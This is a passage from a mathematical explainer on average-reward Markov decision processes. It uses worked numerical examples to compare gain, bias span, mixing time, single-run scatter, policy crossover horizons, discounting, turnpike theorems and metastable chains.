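Suppose the symmetric two-state chain from the previous section takes one step a second, switches between A and B with probability p = 0.000001 at each step, and gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. Its gain is then 1/2, and its mixing time is about 347,000 steps, or four days.

In state A, the Poisson equation is

$$\tfrac12+h(A)=1+(1-p)\,h(A)+p\,h(B),\qquad\text{so}\qquad h(A)-h(B)=\frac{1}{2p}=500{,}000$$

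With the usual convention, A has a bias of 250,000 and B a bias of −250,000. A run that starts in A can expect to collect 250,000 more than half a unit per second, and it expects to collect most of this surplus in the first couple of weeks. Summing the expected rewards step by step gives the average exactly:

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\dots+r_{T-1}\mid s_0=A\right]=\frac12+\frac{1-(1-2p)^T}{4pT}$$

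After one mixing time, $(1-2p)^T$ is 1/2 and the expected average is 0.86. The expected reward has fallen to 0.75 by then, but the average includes four days when the expected reward was higher. The gain is therefore still a bad forecast of the average when the chain officially counts as mixed.

By the time the error falls to 0.01, $(1-2p)^T$ is negligible, leaving an error of 1/(4pT). This equals 0.01 when T is 25 million seconds, or 289 days, which is 72 mixing times. The general bounds are looser. The span/T bound guarantees this accuracy only after 579 days, and the bound of three mixing times divided by ε only after 1,203 days.

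### What one run collects

All of these figures concern the expected average, which is taken over many runs, but the owner of one agent sees only one run. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the two-state chain starts in A or B. The chain then starts in its stationary distribution, so the expected average is exactly 1/2 at every horizon. But after a day, there is a 92% chance that the chain has never switched, in which case its realised average is exactly 1 or 0.

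For a single run, the cancellation that produced the span bound leaves something behind. The bias of the next state usually differs from what one would expect given the current state, and this difference is a surprise, good or bad. If the reward depends only on the state, the total for one run is

$$r_0+\dots+r_{T-1}=Tg+h(s_0)-h(s_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(h(s_t)-\mathbb{E}\left[h(s_t)\mid s_{t-1}\right]\Big)$$

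*Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan, 2024) builds its analysis on this decomposition, which explains why the two kinds of error shrink at different rates. The starting state contributes a fixed amount to the total reward, so its effect on the average falls as 1/T. The surprises continue throughout the run. Each has an expected value of zero whatever happened before it, so they are uncorrelated and their variances add. The standard deviation of their total therefore grows as √T, and dividing by T leaves a scatter in the average that falls as 1/√T.

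In the two-state chain, a switch has a one-in-a-million chance and produces a surprise of about 500,000, while a step without a switch produces almost none. The variance per step is 0.000001 × 500,000² = 250,000, so the standard deviation is 500. After T steps, the average has a standard deviation of about 500/√T. This falls to 0.01 when √T is 50,000, after 2.5 billion seconds, or 79 years.

The same figure follows from Levin and Peres, who calculate the variance of a sum of rewards from the eigenvalues of a reversible chain. In the two-state chain, every two relaxation times of a run, or a million seconds here, count as about one independent sample. The average of n fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 0.01 when n is 2,500, so the run must last 2,500 million seconds, which is again 79 years.

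| Length of run, starting in A | Expected average | Standard deviation of one run's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 4 days | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 289 days | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 10 years | 0.501 | 0.03 |
| 79 years | 0.5001 | 0.01 |

After 289 days the chain has switched only about 25 times. The expected average is within 0.01 of the gain, but in roughly a third of runs the average is more than 0.1 away from it. Riemer and colleagues describe the return mixing time as the time it takes to form an accurate estimate of the true reward rate. That is right when averaging over many runs, but an accurate estimate from a single run of this chain takes 100 times as long.

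Discarding the beginning of the run, a common remedy called burn-in, reduces only one of the two errors. If the owner ignores the first month, the starting state has almost no effect on what follows, but the average of the remaining data still takes 79 years to settle. If p were exactly zero, the scatter would never shrink.

Published theorems bound this scatter, but the bounds can be far too loose to serve as forecasts. In the two-state chain, 95% of runs have an average within 0.01 of the gain after about 300 years. Levin and Peres prove a bound that guarantees this after discarding the first 17 days and averaging over the next 3,200 years. A cruder bound uses only the mixing time. Rewards many mixing times apart are nearly uncorrelated, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the mean squared deviation of a T-step total from Tg is at most T(1 + 4 × mixing time). Combined with Chebyshev's inequality,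 which limits how often a quantity is far from its expected value, this gives about 8,800 years.

Sayedana and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total is within

$$K\sqrt{2T\ln(2/\delta)}+\mathrm{span}(h)$$

of Tg, where K is the largest possible surprise. This covers every policy for which the Poisson equation has a solution with a single gain, reversible or not, so it applies to the hurrying robot too. But it treats every step as if it could bring the largest surprise. In the two-state chain K is about 500,000, a thousand times the standard deviation, and the guarantee takes 580 million years to reach 0.01. They also offer a version for policies in general that replaces K and the span with the journey time D, on the grounds that no policy's span can exceed D times the largest reward. The agent that could leave a bad street at once but rarely tries is a counterexample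 to that step, although it does hold for optimal policies.

### Slow chains whose average settles quickly

A short mixing time guarantees a small span, but the span can also be small when the mixing time is long. If A and B both give a reward of 1/2, every bias is zero and the average equals the gain from the first second on, even though the chain takes four days to mix. More generally, if the two states' rewards differ by c, the expected average is never more than c/2 from the gain. Slow movement between regions delays the average only to the extent that the regions' rewards differ.

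Kearns and Singh preferred their own measure, the return mixing time, because it can be much shorter than the ordinary mixing time when a policy quickly reaches a set of states with the same payoff but takes a long time to spread out within that set. An example would be a household robot that cleans equally well in either wing of a building and rarely crosses between them.

Zurek and Chen use an example with two states whose rewards are nearly equal. The first gives a reward of 1/2 + 1/n per step, and each step has a 1/n chance of moving the agent to the second, which gives 1/2 per step and which the agent never leaves. An agent that starts in the first state stays there for n steps on average and gets an extra 1/n on each, so its expected total reward is exactly 1 higher than if it had started in the second. The span is therefore 1 for every n, while the mixing time grows in proportion to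 n. When n is a million, the mixing time is about 1.4 million steps, but the expected average reward is never more than a millionth away from the gain.

Riemer and colleagues warn against dwelling on the choice between definitions of mixing, arguing that they all scale alike with the number of states. These examples are exceptions, because the return mixing time stays at one step however slowly the chain mixes. As a claim about one policy's expected reward, the third step of the argument is wrong in both directions, because the average can match the gain long before the chain has mixed or still be far from it afterwards. The span divided by the length of the run is a better guide to the error.

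### Mixing times for a single quantity

Statisticians face the same problem when they use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for estimating averages over a complicated distribution. They build a chain with that stationary distribution, run it, and average some function of the states. They usually care about only a few functions, so Rabinovich, Ramdas and colleagues (2016), in *Function-Specific Mixing Times and Concentration Away from Equilibrium*, define a mixing time $T_f(\delta)$ for each function f. It is the first step n at which the expected value of f is within δ of its long-run average μ from every starting state. If f is the reward, μ is the gain.

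The position of the walker from the previous section, which pauses half the time and has no preferred direction, takes on the order of n² steps to mix on a circle of n places. But suppose that n is even and the reward is 1 on odd-numbered places and 0 on even ones. After one step the walker is equally likely to be on an odd or an even place, wherever it started, so this reward function mixes in one step. Rabinovich and colleagues also show that when the tolerance is not too small, a function whose value at each place is drawn at random usually mixes well before the walk does.

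Their main theorem limits how far the average over one run is likely to stray. For a run of N steps and a function with values between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\left[\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}f(X_n)\ge\mu+\varepsilon\right]\le\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2N}{8\,T_f(\varepsilon/2)}\right)$$

The same bound applies to averages that are too low, since one can replace f by 1 − f. The theorem requires the run to last at least $T_f(\varepsilon/2)$ steps and to start from a distribution under which the expected value of f is within ε/2 of μ. Discarding the first $T_f(\varepsilon/2)$ steps satisfies the second condition.

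The proof works by looking at the chain only once every $T_f(\varepsilon/2)$ steps. Given the value at one such step, the expected value at the next is within ε/2 of μ, so these widely spaced values behave much like independent samples. The full run consists of $T_f(\varepsilon/2)$ such sequences, interleaved, and averaging over them gives the bound. Rabinovich and colleagues assume throughout that the chain is reversible and has finitely many states. They need reversibility to estimate $T_f$ with eigenvalue methods, but the proof of this bound doesn't use it, so the bound also covers chains like the hurrying robot's.

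The division by $T_f$ is unavoidable in general. Rabinovich and colleagues construct chains for which any substantially stronger bound of this form would be false, even if the chain starts in its stationary distribution. This is because, as in the coin toss between A and B, high averages from some starting states can cancel low averages from others without making any single run more typical.

For the odd and even places, the bound guarantees that at least 95% of runs come within 0.01 of the long-run average after about 295,000 steps. The true figure is about 9,600, because the values are in effect independent coin tosses. Both figures are negligible compared with the mixing time of a circle with a million places. However, choosing the right function helps only if that function settles faster than the chain. In the chain that gives a reward in A and not in B, the reward itself takes a long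 time to settle, and the same bound gives 21,500 years.

Rabinovich and colleagues tested this on simplified versions of three statistical problems. One uses 23 records of temperature and component failure to estimate the chance of failure at 65°F. The worst-case error in that estimate fell from about 0.3 to 0.01 over two steps of the chain, while a standard bound based on the whole distribution predicted that this would take ten. In another, a clinical trial with 50 patients, they tracked both the success probability and whether it exceeds one half. The error for the yes-or-no question fell faster over the first few steps, by about a factor of ten, before both errors settled into the same rate of decline.

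The third problem shows the largest difference. The chain sorts ten reaction times, five from healthy people and five from people with schizophrenia, into two clusters, and the function records whether the clusters match the two groups exactly. Its expected value came within 0.01 of the long-run average after 96 steps, while the standard bound was 31,253 steps. Much of that difference would remain even with a tight bound, because the reported spectral gap of 0.000383 implies that the full distribution needs at least 10,000 steps to get within 0.01 of stationarity. One possible explanation is that the chain rarely moves from one labelling of the clusters to the other. That would slow the convergence of the full distribution but not of the function's expected value, because swapping the two labels leaves the function unchanged.

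In the same example, the simplest function-specific bound was 25,374 steps, hardly better than the standard one. A more refined bound was 98 steps, but calculating it required detailed knowledge of the chain's eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Rabinovich and colleagues had shrunk each problem until they could compute these, for example to 289 states in the failure problem. Their results show that a useful quantity can settle a hundred times sooner than the whole chain in a realistic problem, but they don't show how often this happens, and none of the three chains is an agent's policy.

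### A rare, large loss

Fast mixing can also give false reassurance. Suppose an agent earns 0.005 at every step but also has an independent one-in-100-million chance at each step of losing a million. The losses average 0.01 per step, so the gain is −0.005 and the agent loses money in the long run.

No step has any influence on the next. The chain has mixed after one step at most, every starting point is worth the same, and the expected average equals the gain at every horizon. But the chance of getting through a million steps without a single loss is

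$$\left(1-10^{-8}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-0.01}\approx0.99$$

99% of million-step runs show a steady profit of 5,000, and nearly all the others show a loss of about 995,000. The expected total, a loss of 5,000, accurately describes the average over all runs but not any individual run. An observer would have to watch for about 300 million steps to have a 95% chance of seeing even one loss.

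The bounds for rewards between 0 and 1 still hold here, but they are of little use. Rescaling the rewards to that range divides them by about a million, which shrinks the loss of 0.01 per step to 0.00000001, so an observer would need about a million times more precision to detect it. Kearns and Singh note that results about finite runs require fixed upper limits on both the mean and the variance of the payoffs. In this example the mean is tiny, but the variance is about 10,000 per step. After a million steps the average still has a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the loss an observer is trying to detect, and reducing that deviation to 0.001 would take 10 billion steps.

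## Which policy collects more within a given horizon

Choosing between two policies requires knowing only which one collects more reward by the deadline. The policy with the higher long-run average may still be behind at that point, and the mixing time alone isn't enough to determine how long it will stay behind.

### What the gain leaves out

Suppose two robots follow the careful policy, but one stays parked for its first million steps. It falls about 333,000 deliveries behind and never catches up, yet both robots have a gain of 1/3. Any fixed loss C lowers the T-step average by C/T, which vanishes as T grows, so two policies with the same gain can differ in total reward by any fixed amount. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls this both obvious and a problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*,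 note that the average ignores any reward an agent collects in finite time.

Hutter gives an example in which this indifference leaves the agent with nothing. An agent can claim a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward is worth (k − 1)/k if it claims at step k. With a deadline of m steps, the best plan is to claim at step m. As m grows, the agent waits longer, and in the limit it waits forever and collects nothing, although it could have had almost 1. The gain can't be used to rule out waiting forever, because it is 0 for every plan.

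### When the higher gain wins

Let policy 1 have the higher gain. Over T steps a policy's expected total differs from T times its gain by at most the span of its bias. In the worst case policy 1 falls short by its whole span while policy 2 exceeds its gain by its whole span, so policy 1 is certainly ahead in expectation once

$$T\,g_1-\mathrm{span}(h_1)>T\,g_2+\mathrm{span}(h_2),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad T>\frac{\mathrm{span}(h_1)+\mathrm{span}(h_2)}{g_1-g_2}$$

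The crossover time is the horizon beyond which the policy with the higher gain has also collected more reward in expectation. It is at most the sum of the two policies' bias spans divided by the gap between their gains. For rewards between 0 and 1, each span is at most three times the policy's mixing time, so the crossover time is at most three times the sum of the two mixing times, divided by the gap. The mixing times alone do not bound the crossover time.

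The careful robot's span is 5/3, the hurrying robot's is 10/7, and their gains differ by 1/21, so the bound is 65 steps. If both start from the depot, the careful robot is ahead for good from step 11. Before that, the lead changes several times because the hurrying robot's deliveries tend to come on every second step. The hurrying robot leads after 2 to 6, 8 and 10 steps, and the careful robot leads after 7 and 9.

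The bound can greatly overestimate the crossover time when two policies share the same slow chain. Suppose one policy follows the chain that switches between A and B once in a million seconds and receives a reward of 1 in A, and a second policy is identical except that it loses a tenth of every reward. The bound on the crossover is 19 million seconds, or 220 days. Starting from A, however, the first policy is ahead after one second, although neither policy's average reward will be close to its gain for months.

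### An upgrade and a search

An agent earns a reward of 0.500 per step. It can upgrade its equipment at the start, which makes it lose 100 in reward once but earn 0.501 per step afterward. Both policies mix almost immediately, since the upgraded agent reaches its permanent state after one step. The total after T steps is 0.501T − 100 with the upgrade and 0.5T without it, so the upgrade takes 100,000 steps to break even. The bound gives the same figure, because the upgrading policy has a span of 100, the other policy has a span of 0, and their gains differ by 0.001.

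After 10,000 steps the upgraded agent's average is 0.491, which is within 0.01 of its gain. Most people would accept that error in a forecast, but the averages still rank the two policies in the wrong order, because the error is ten times the difference between their gains.

In the second example, an agent can earn 0.5 per second indefinitely or search for something better. Searching pays 0.4 per second and succeeds with a chance of 10⁻⁹ per second, after which the reward is 1 per second for ever. The searching policy has a gain of 1. Its mixing time is the time by which the chance of having found nothing has fallen to 1/4, which is about 44 years. With p = 10⁻⁹, its expected total is very nearly

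$$T-0.6\,\frac{1-e^{-pT}}{p}$$

This exceeds 0.5T when pT is about 0.376, or after about 12 years. Searching has the higher expected reward per second after 5.8 years, and the agent then needs about as long again to make up the reward it lost earlier. The bound from the spans is 38 years.

The crossover therefore comes after 100,000 mixing times for the upgrade and about a quarter of a mixing time for the search. We can't tell from the mixing time alone whether the gain ranks policies correctly within the horizon.

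At the 12-year crossover, 69% of searches have found nothing. A successful run also needs time to make up its earlier losses, so it is ahead only if it succeeded within the first five sixths of the period, which 27% of all runs did. It takes 26 years for half of all runs to be ahead. An owner with a single agent might therefore reasonably object to the claim that searching collects more after 12 years. Latha and colleagues allow for this objection by letting a measure of risk replace the expected value. One such measure, conditional value-at-risk, averages over a chosen share of the worst runs. If that share is one half, it includes no successful search for the first 22 years, so searching scores 0.4 per second over that time, less than the safe policy's 0.5.

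### Ties in the gain, and the last crossing

When two policies have equal gains, the bound divides by zero, and the natural quantity to compare instead is the bias. If each policy's biases average zero in the long run, the influence of the final state fades and the expected total approaches Tg + h(s). For a chain that alternates forever, this is true only after averaging over neighbouring horizons. One policy's lead over the other therefore approaches the difference between their biases in the starting state. For the parked robot, that difference is the 333,000 deliveries it lost.

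*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) defines a policy as bias-optimal if it has the highest gain and, among the policies with that gain, the highest bias in every state. An equivalent criterion, average-overtaking optimality, requires that no rival be ahead in total reward when the comparison is averaged over successive horizons. Bias optimality corrects the choice between the two robots but has no effect on the upgrade, because bias matters only when the gains are tied.

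Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe gain optimality as "often too asymptotic" and treat bias optimality as one of the first rungs on a ladder. The discounted value of a policy shows where the rungs come from. For γ close to 1,

$$V_\gamma(s)=\frac{g}{1-\gamma}+h(s)+\text{terms that vanish as }\gamma\to1$$

Policies are ranked first by gain, then by bias if their gains are equal, and then by further terms if their biases are also equal. A policy that ranks highest in this order is Blackwell-optimal, meaning it maximises the discounted sum from every state for all discount factors above some value less than 1.

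Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof that such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. A policy's discounted value from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is zero either for every γ or for only finitely many. There are finitely many pairs of policies to compare, so their order stops changing once γ is above some value less than 1.

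Below the last discount factor at which the policies' values cross, a larger discount factor need not give a more far-sighted choice. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses once between three streams of reward. The first gives 1 immediately and nothing afterward. The second gives 0, then 6, then −8, so its value is 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. The third has value (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which equals 1 at γ = 3/4 and is lower everywhere else. The first is Blackwell-optimal, but it ties with the third at γ = 3/4, so a programmer who chose that discount factor might get the third. All three have a gain of 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that, if the process has enough states, the better of two policies can switch back and forth at any chosen list of discount factors.

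*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to the length of a model's reasoning. It analyses a small decision process in which two policies always reach the right answer, one in fewer steps on average, and a third is right only with probability p. The first two have the same undiscounted accuracy, but discounting selects the shorter one when the discount factor γ is above a threshold that lies between p and 1.

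### The best plan for a long deadline

So far each agent has followed one policy for the whole run. An agent that knows its deadline can do better by changing its behaviour as the deadline approaches. Turnpike theorems describe when the best plan for a long but finite run starts the same way as the best plan for an endless one. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) traces the name to a resemblance to a road map, where the best route joins a motorway, stays on it for most of the journey and leaves it near the end.

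The robot's best choice on the road changes near the deadline. With one step left, it should hurry, because hurrying yields 0.8 deliveries on average and taking care yields 0.5. With two steps left, it should take care, since that gives it a second try if the first fails. With three left it should hurry, and with four or more it should always take care. Starting from the depot with 10 steps left, this plan makes 3.37 deliveries on average, compared with 3.14 for always hurrying and 3.11 for always taking care. So the long-run policy of always taking care makes the right first decision for this deadline, even though following it throughout yields fewer deliveries than always hurrying.

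The theorem has a short proof when rewards are discounted. In every state, the best action for an endless run beats the inferior ones by at least some margin Δ. As the number of remaining steps grows, each state's value converges to its value in an endless run. Once every value is within Δ/2 of its limit, no inferior action can be optimal for the steps that remain.

Without discounting, the totals grow without limit, so this argument fails. Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, replaces it with one about increments. Let W_k(s) be the best expected total from state s with k steps left, and let the increment at s be the amount one more step would add to it. The highest gain and the gain of the policy that makes the best first decision in every state both lie between the smallest and largest increments. If the increments become nearly equal across states, the two gains must be close.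 Once the difference between the largest and smallest increments is less than the gap between the highest gain and the next highest, that policy must have the highest gain.

The increments do level out if the highest gain is the same from every starting state and no policy that attains it is periodic. The upgrade and the search both meet these conditions. The agent should buy the upgrade if more than 100,000 steps remain. It should search while more than 6.3 years remain, because the chance of finding something in a second of searching, multiplied by the extra reward of 0.5 per second for the rest of the run, exceeds the 0.1 by which that second reduces reward. Over ten years, searching until the end collects less than the safe option, but searching for 3.7 years and then giving up collects more.

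In an example by Piunovskiy, the best first action never settles as the horizon grows. A walker jumps down a staircase, whose height corresponds to the horizon, and collects a reward for every jump that starts at stair 0 or above. A plain jump covers two stairs and earns 2. A risky jump earns slightly more and usually covers two stairs, but sometimes three. The plain jump earns more per stair, and it is the best choice from every even-numbered stair above 0, but the risky jump is best from every odd-numbered stair, however high. A walker who makes only plain jumps from an odd stair reaches stair 1, from which it gets one more rewarded jump, just as it would from stair 0. It therefore has a stair to spare, and can use it on a three-stair jump without losing any later reward. Plain jumps never change whether the walker is on an odd or even stair, which is the kind of periodicity that the conditions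 exclude.

If several policies tie for the highest gain, the theorem guarantees only that the first action belongs to one of them, and the best choice may keep changing as the deadline moves.

### How long the horizon may have to be

The number of states alone does not bound these horizons. The upgrade has only two states, and its crossover grows without bound as the improvement shrinks. Discounting doesn't remove the problem. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) gives a three-state example in which an agent chooses between a reward of 1 on every later step and a single immediate reward worth slightly less than that stream. With γ = 0.9, the stream is worth 9. If the immediate reward falls short of 9 by one part in ten billion, an agent planning for a deadline takes it unless at least about 220 steps remain.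 Shrinking the shortfall further makes this horizon arbitrarily long.

Fixing the precision of the rewards and probabilities limits how late the last crossing can come, but the limit can be enormous. Grand-Clément and Petrik assume that these numbers are all fractions with a common denominator and derive a discount factor that is certainly beyond the last crossing. For the three-state robot, their formula requires 1/(1 − γ) to be about 10⁶¹, whereas care overtakes hurrying at γ = 0.865, where 1/(1 − γ) is 7.4.

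Some processes need discount factors extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews constructions with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) has to be of order 2^(n/3) before every discounted optimum is Blackwell-optimal, so it doubles with every three added states. These constructions rely on random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, all rewards are whole numbers, and the goal is only the highest long-run average reward, it is enough for 1/(1 − γ) to reach 8Wn³, where W is the largest reward in absolute value.

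Finding the best first action for a given deadline can be hard too. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) prove in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that deciding whether a given action is the best first one is EXPTIME-complete when the deadline is written in binary. Every general method therefore needs exponential time on some inputs. The obvious method works backwards from the deadline one step at a time, so a deadline of a billion steps takes a billion rounds. Finding a policy with the highest gain is easier, since linear programming does it in polynomial time.

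### Objectives that state a horizon

An owner who knows the deadline can maximise the expected total reward by then. This ranks policies correctly by definition, but the best plan depends on the time remaining and ignores whatever comes after the deadline, as with the robot that hurries on its last step. Hutter adds that the lifetime is often unknown, partly because people keep a system running longer if it performs well.

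An agent that always plans the next few steps, as chess programs do, has no fixed deadline, but Hutter shows that it can keep changing its plan. If the agent with the single reward to claim always looks two steps ahead, it prefers at every step to claim at the next one, where the reward is slightly larger, so it never claims the reward.

Discounting by a constant factor γ avoids this inconsistency and also sets a soft horizon. The first 1/(1 − γ) steps, called the effective horizon, carry about 63% of the total weight. Hutter instead counts the steps needed to reach half the weight, which gives 14 rather than 20 for γ = 0.95. The discounted sum is also the expected total reward of an agent that has a 1 − γ chance of being switched off after each step. That agent's expected lifetime is 1/(1 − γ) steps.

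The three choices respond differently to the two kinds of horizon:

| Higher-gain choice | Its mixing time | Fixed deadline at which following it throughout pays | Time left above which the best plan always starts with it | Effective horizon above which discounting favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take care, from the depot | 5 steps | 11 steps | 3 steps | 7.4 steps |
| Buy the upgrade | 1 step | 100,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
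| Search | 44 years | 12 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |

A random lifetime that averages 6.3 years is worth as much to the search as a fixed lifetime of 12 years, because some random lifetimes are far longer than average and a success yields the most reward in those. If an owner with a firm 10-year deadline set the effective horizon to 10 years, the agent would therefore search to the end, which is the wrong choice.

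The effective horizon is related to the span in the same way as the deadline is. Substituting the Poisson equation into the discounted sum gives

$$\left|(1-\gamma)V_\gamma(s)-g\right|\le(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{span}(h)$$

This is the earlier bound of span/T with T replaced by 1/(1 − γ). Zurek and Chen (2023), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs*, use this connection to find policies with nearly the highest gain by solving a discounted problem. They set γ = 1 − ε/H, where H is the span of an optimal policy's bias. This gives an effective horizon of H/ε steps, and a good enough solution to the discounted problem then has a gain within about ε of the best.

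Using H requires knowing its value. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024) prove in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* that no amount of data fixed in advance is always enough to estimate H, even if that amount can depend on H and the numbers of states and actions. In their three-state example, one policy is optimal while a reward R is below 1/2, with H equal to 1/2. When R is just above 1/2, the optimal policy relies on a move that succeeds with a small probability p, and H jumps to about R/p, which is about 500 if p = 0.001. The data needed to tell whether R is above or below 1/2 grows without limit as R approaches 1/2. They instead estimate D, the journey time from the previous section, because H is never larger than D.

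Researchers in formal verification, who prove that systems meet their specifications, call the long-run average the mean payoff. They also have a stricter objective with an explicit horizon, which Gaba and Guha (2025) describe in *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* as taking the mean over a finite window that slides along the run. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (2019) defines this objective using a "good window", which starts at a given step and reaches the required average within L steps. The direct version requires a good window from every step of the run. A weaker version requires this only after some point, so, like the gain, it is unaffected by any finite beginning of the run.

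For a required average of 0.5, the upgrade satisfies the direct version only if the window length L is at least 100,000, so L works like the payback period of an investment. The search eventually succeeds, so it satisfies the weaker version with probability 1 however short the window is. With a 12-year window, though, it satisfies the direct version in only 27% of runs.

Runs of bad luck can make an agent fail a window objective. If an agent earns 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, its gain is 1/2, but sooner or later it will have L zeros in a row, whatever L is. It therefore fails even the weaker version for every required average above 0. Window objectives do have a computational advantage. Gaba and Guha maximise the expected window value while guaranteeing a minimum, in polynomial time when L is fixed. If L only has to be finite, the problem is in NP ∩ coNP, a class for which no general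 polynomial method is known. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) continues this work and describes window objectives as finitary versions of the mean payoff.

### When nobody knows the horizon

The gain is easiest to defend when the run will be long but its length is unknown. Tuynman and colleagues consider it ideal for long-term learning because it has no horizon or discount factor to tune. In *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) note that discounting makes sense where rewards earn interest, as in economics, but not in general. They add that lifts, climate control and stock-keeping are commonly judged by their steady state.

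*Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (2008) proves that every Markov decision process with finitely many states has a uniform value, meaning that for any tolerance, a single strategy has an expected average reward within that tolerance of the best possible at every sufficiently long horizon. The upgrade, for instance, is within 0.01 per step of the best choice at every horizon beyond about 9,100 steps, even though it collects less than keeping the old equipment at horizons shorter than 100,000 steps. Keeping the old equipment never trails the best choice by more than 0.001 per step, but its loss in total reward grows without limit as the horizon lengthens.

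A "sufficiently long" horizon may still be longer than any deployment, and the gain is sensitive to details that have almost no effect before that horizon. If the search's chance of success were zero instead of one in a billion per second, its gain would fall from 1 to 0.4, but its expected average reward over the first year would fall only from 0.409 to 0.400. Tuynman and colleagues acknowledge that this sensitivity to small changes in the model is a drawback of using an asymptotic criterion.

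Hutter proposes a compromise in which the horizon grows with the agent's age. Reward at step k gets the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), which gives an agent of age k an effective horizon of k further steps. Nobody has to choose a timescale, and the agent never reverses its plans merely because time has passed. Such an agent would wait until it was about 200,000 steps old before buying the upgrade. It spends nothing if the run ends before then, but if the run goes on for much longer, the delay lowers its total reward by about 200.

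Hutter also proves that if the long-run average reward and the discounted value of future rewards, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1, both settle to a limit as the agent ages, then the two limits are equal. This holds for any bounded sequence of rewards and any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum. Either limit can fail to exist. Rewards that alternate between 1 and 0 average 1/2 in the long run, but their value under a constant discount factor keeps alternating. If the runs of ones and zeros double in length each time, the average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Even when both limits exist, the theorem only covers the value of a given stream of rewards, so an agent with too short a horizon can still choose a stream that is worse than another by both measures.

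## What can be said before a slow chain has mixed

The search from the previous section takes 44 years to mix, but its first year is easy to predict. It has a 97% chance of finding nothing that year, in which case it earns 0.4 per second throughout. Many slow chains are predictable in this way because they consist of metastable regions. A metastable region is a set of states that the chain rarely leaves and within which it settles quickly.

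### Two fast pairs joined by a rare switch

Suppose a chain has four states, A1, A2, B1 and B2, with rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. At each step it has a one-in-ten chance of moving to the other state of its pair. It also has a tiny chance of changing pairs, which is p = 0.000002 from A to B and q = 0.000001 from B to A. With the states in that order, the transition probabilities are

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.9-p&0.1&p&0\\0.1&0.9-p&0&p\\q&0&0.9-q&0.1\\0&q&0.1&0.9-q\end{pmatrix}$$

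Within a pair, the chain takes four steps to come within 1/4 of an even split between the two states. An even split gives an average reward of 0.8 in pair A and 0.2 in pair B. On each step, the chain is twice as likely to leave A when in A as it is to leave B when in B, so in the long run it spends a third of its time in A. Its gain is 0.8/3 + 2(0.2)/3 = 0.4, and its mixing time is about 327,000 steps.

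A run that starts in A1 expects a surplus of 1 over the local average of 0.8, because A1 is the better state of the pair. After 100 steps this surplus adds only 0.01 to the average. From then on the main source of error is the chance of leaving. Over a run of T steps that is short compared with the wait for a switch, the chain spends an expected share pT/2 of its time in B, so

$$\text{expected average}\approx g_A-\frac{pT}{2}\,(g_A-g_B)$$

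where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two local averages. The error reaches 0.01 at about 17,000 steps. For a run that starts in B1 it takes about 34,500 steps, because exits from B are rarer. The gain becomes accurate to within 0.01 only after 13.3 million steps from A and 6.7 million from B. At the horizons in between, neither number is a good forecast.

| Length of run | Expected average from A1 | Expected average from B1 | Runs from A1 that have never left A |
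|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.810 | 0.210 | 99.98% |
| 10,000 | 0.794 | 0.203 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 0.746 | 0.227 | 82% |
| 1 million | 0.527 | 0.337 | 14% |
| 13.3 million | 0.410 | 0.395 | 0% |

For a single run, the local average stays useful for longer than these expected values suggest. At 100,000 steps the expected average has fallen to 0.746 because some runs have left A, but 82% are still there, with averages close to 0.8. The averages of runs that stay in A also vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.01 after 3,600 steps.

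### From nearly decomposable systems to local stationarity

The matrix above has large entries in two blocks on the diagonal and tiny ones elsewhere. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, call such a system nearly decomposable. They show that, as the entries outside the blocks approach zero, one can treat the system as independent subsystems plus an aggregate system that links them. Here the subsystems are the two pairs with p and q set to zero. The aggregate has two states, "in A" and "in B", with rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and switches between them with probabilities p and q.

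*Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* bases the result on the condition that each subsystem contributes one significant eigenvalue. The four-state chain has eigenvalues of 1, 0.999997, 0.8 and 0.799997. The two near 1 correspond to the two pairs of states, and the other two to the fast movement within the pairs. A third eigenvalue near 1 would mean that one of the pairs contained another slow switch. Pierre-Jacques Courtois later worked out the error of this approximation for transition probability matrices. The aggregate is exact for the four-state chain because both states in a pair have the same chance of leaving it.

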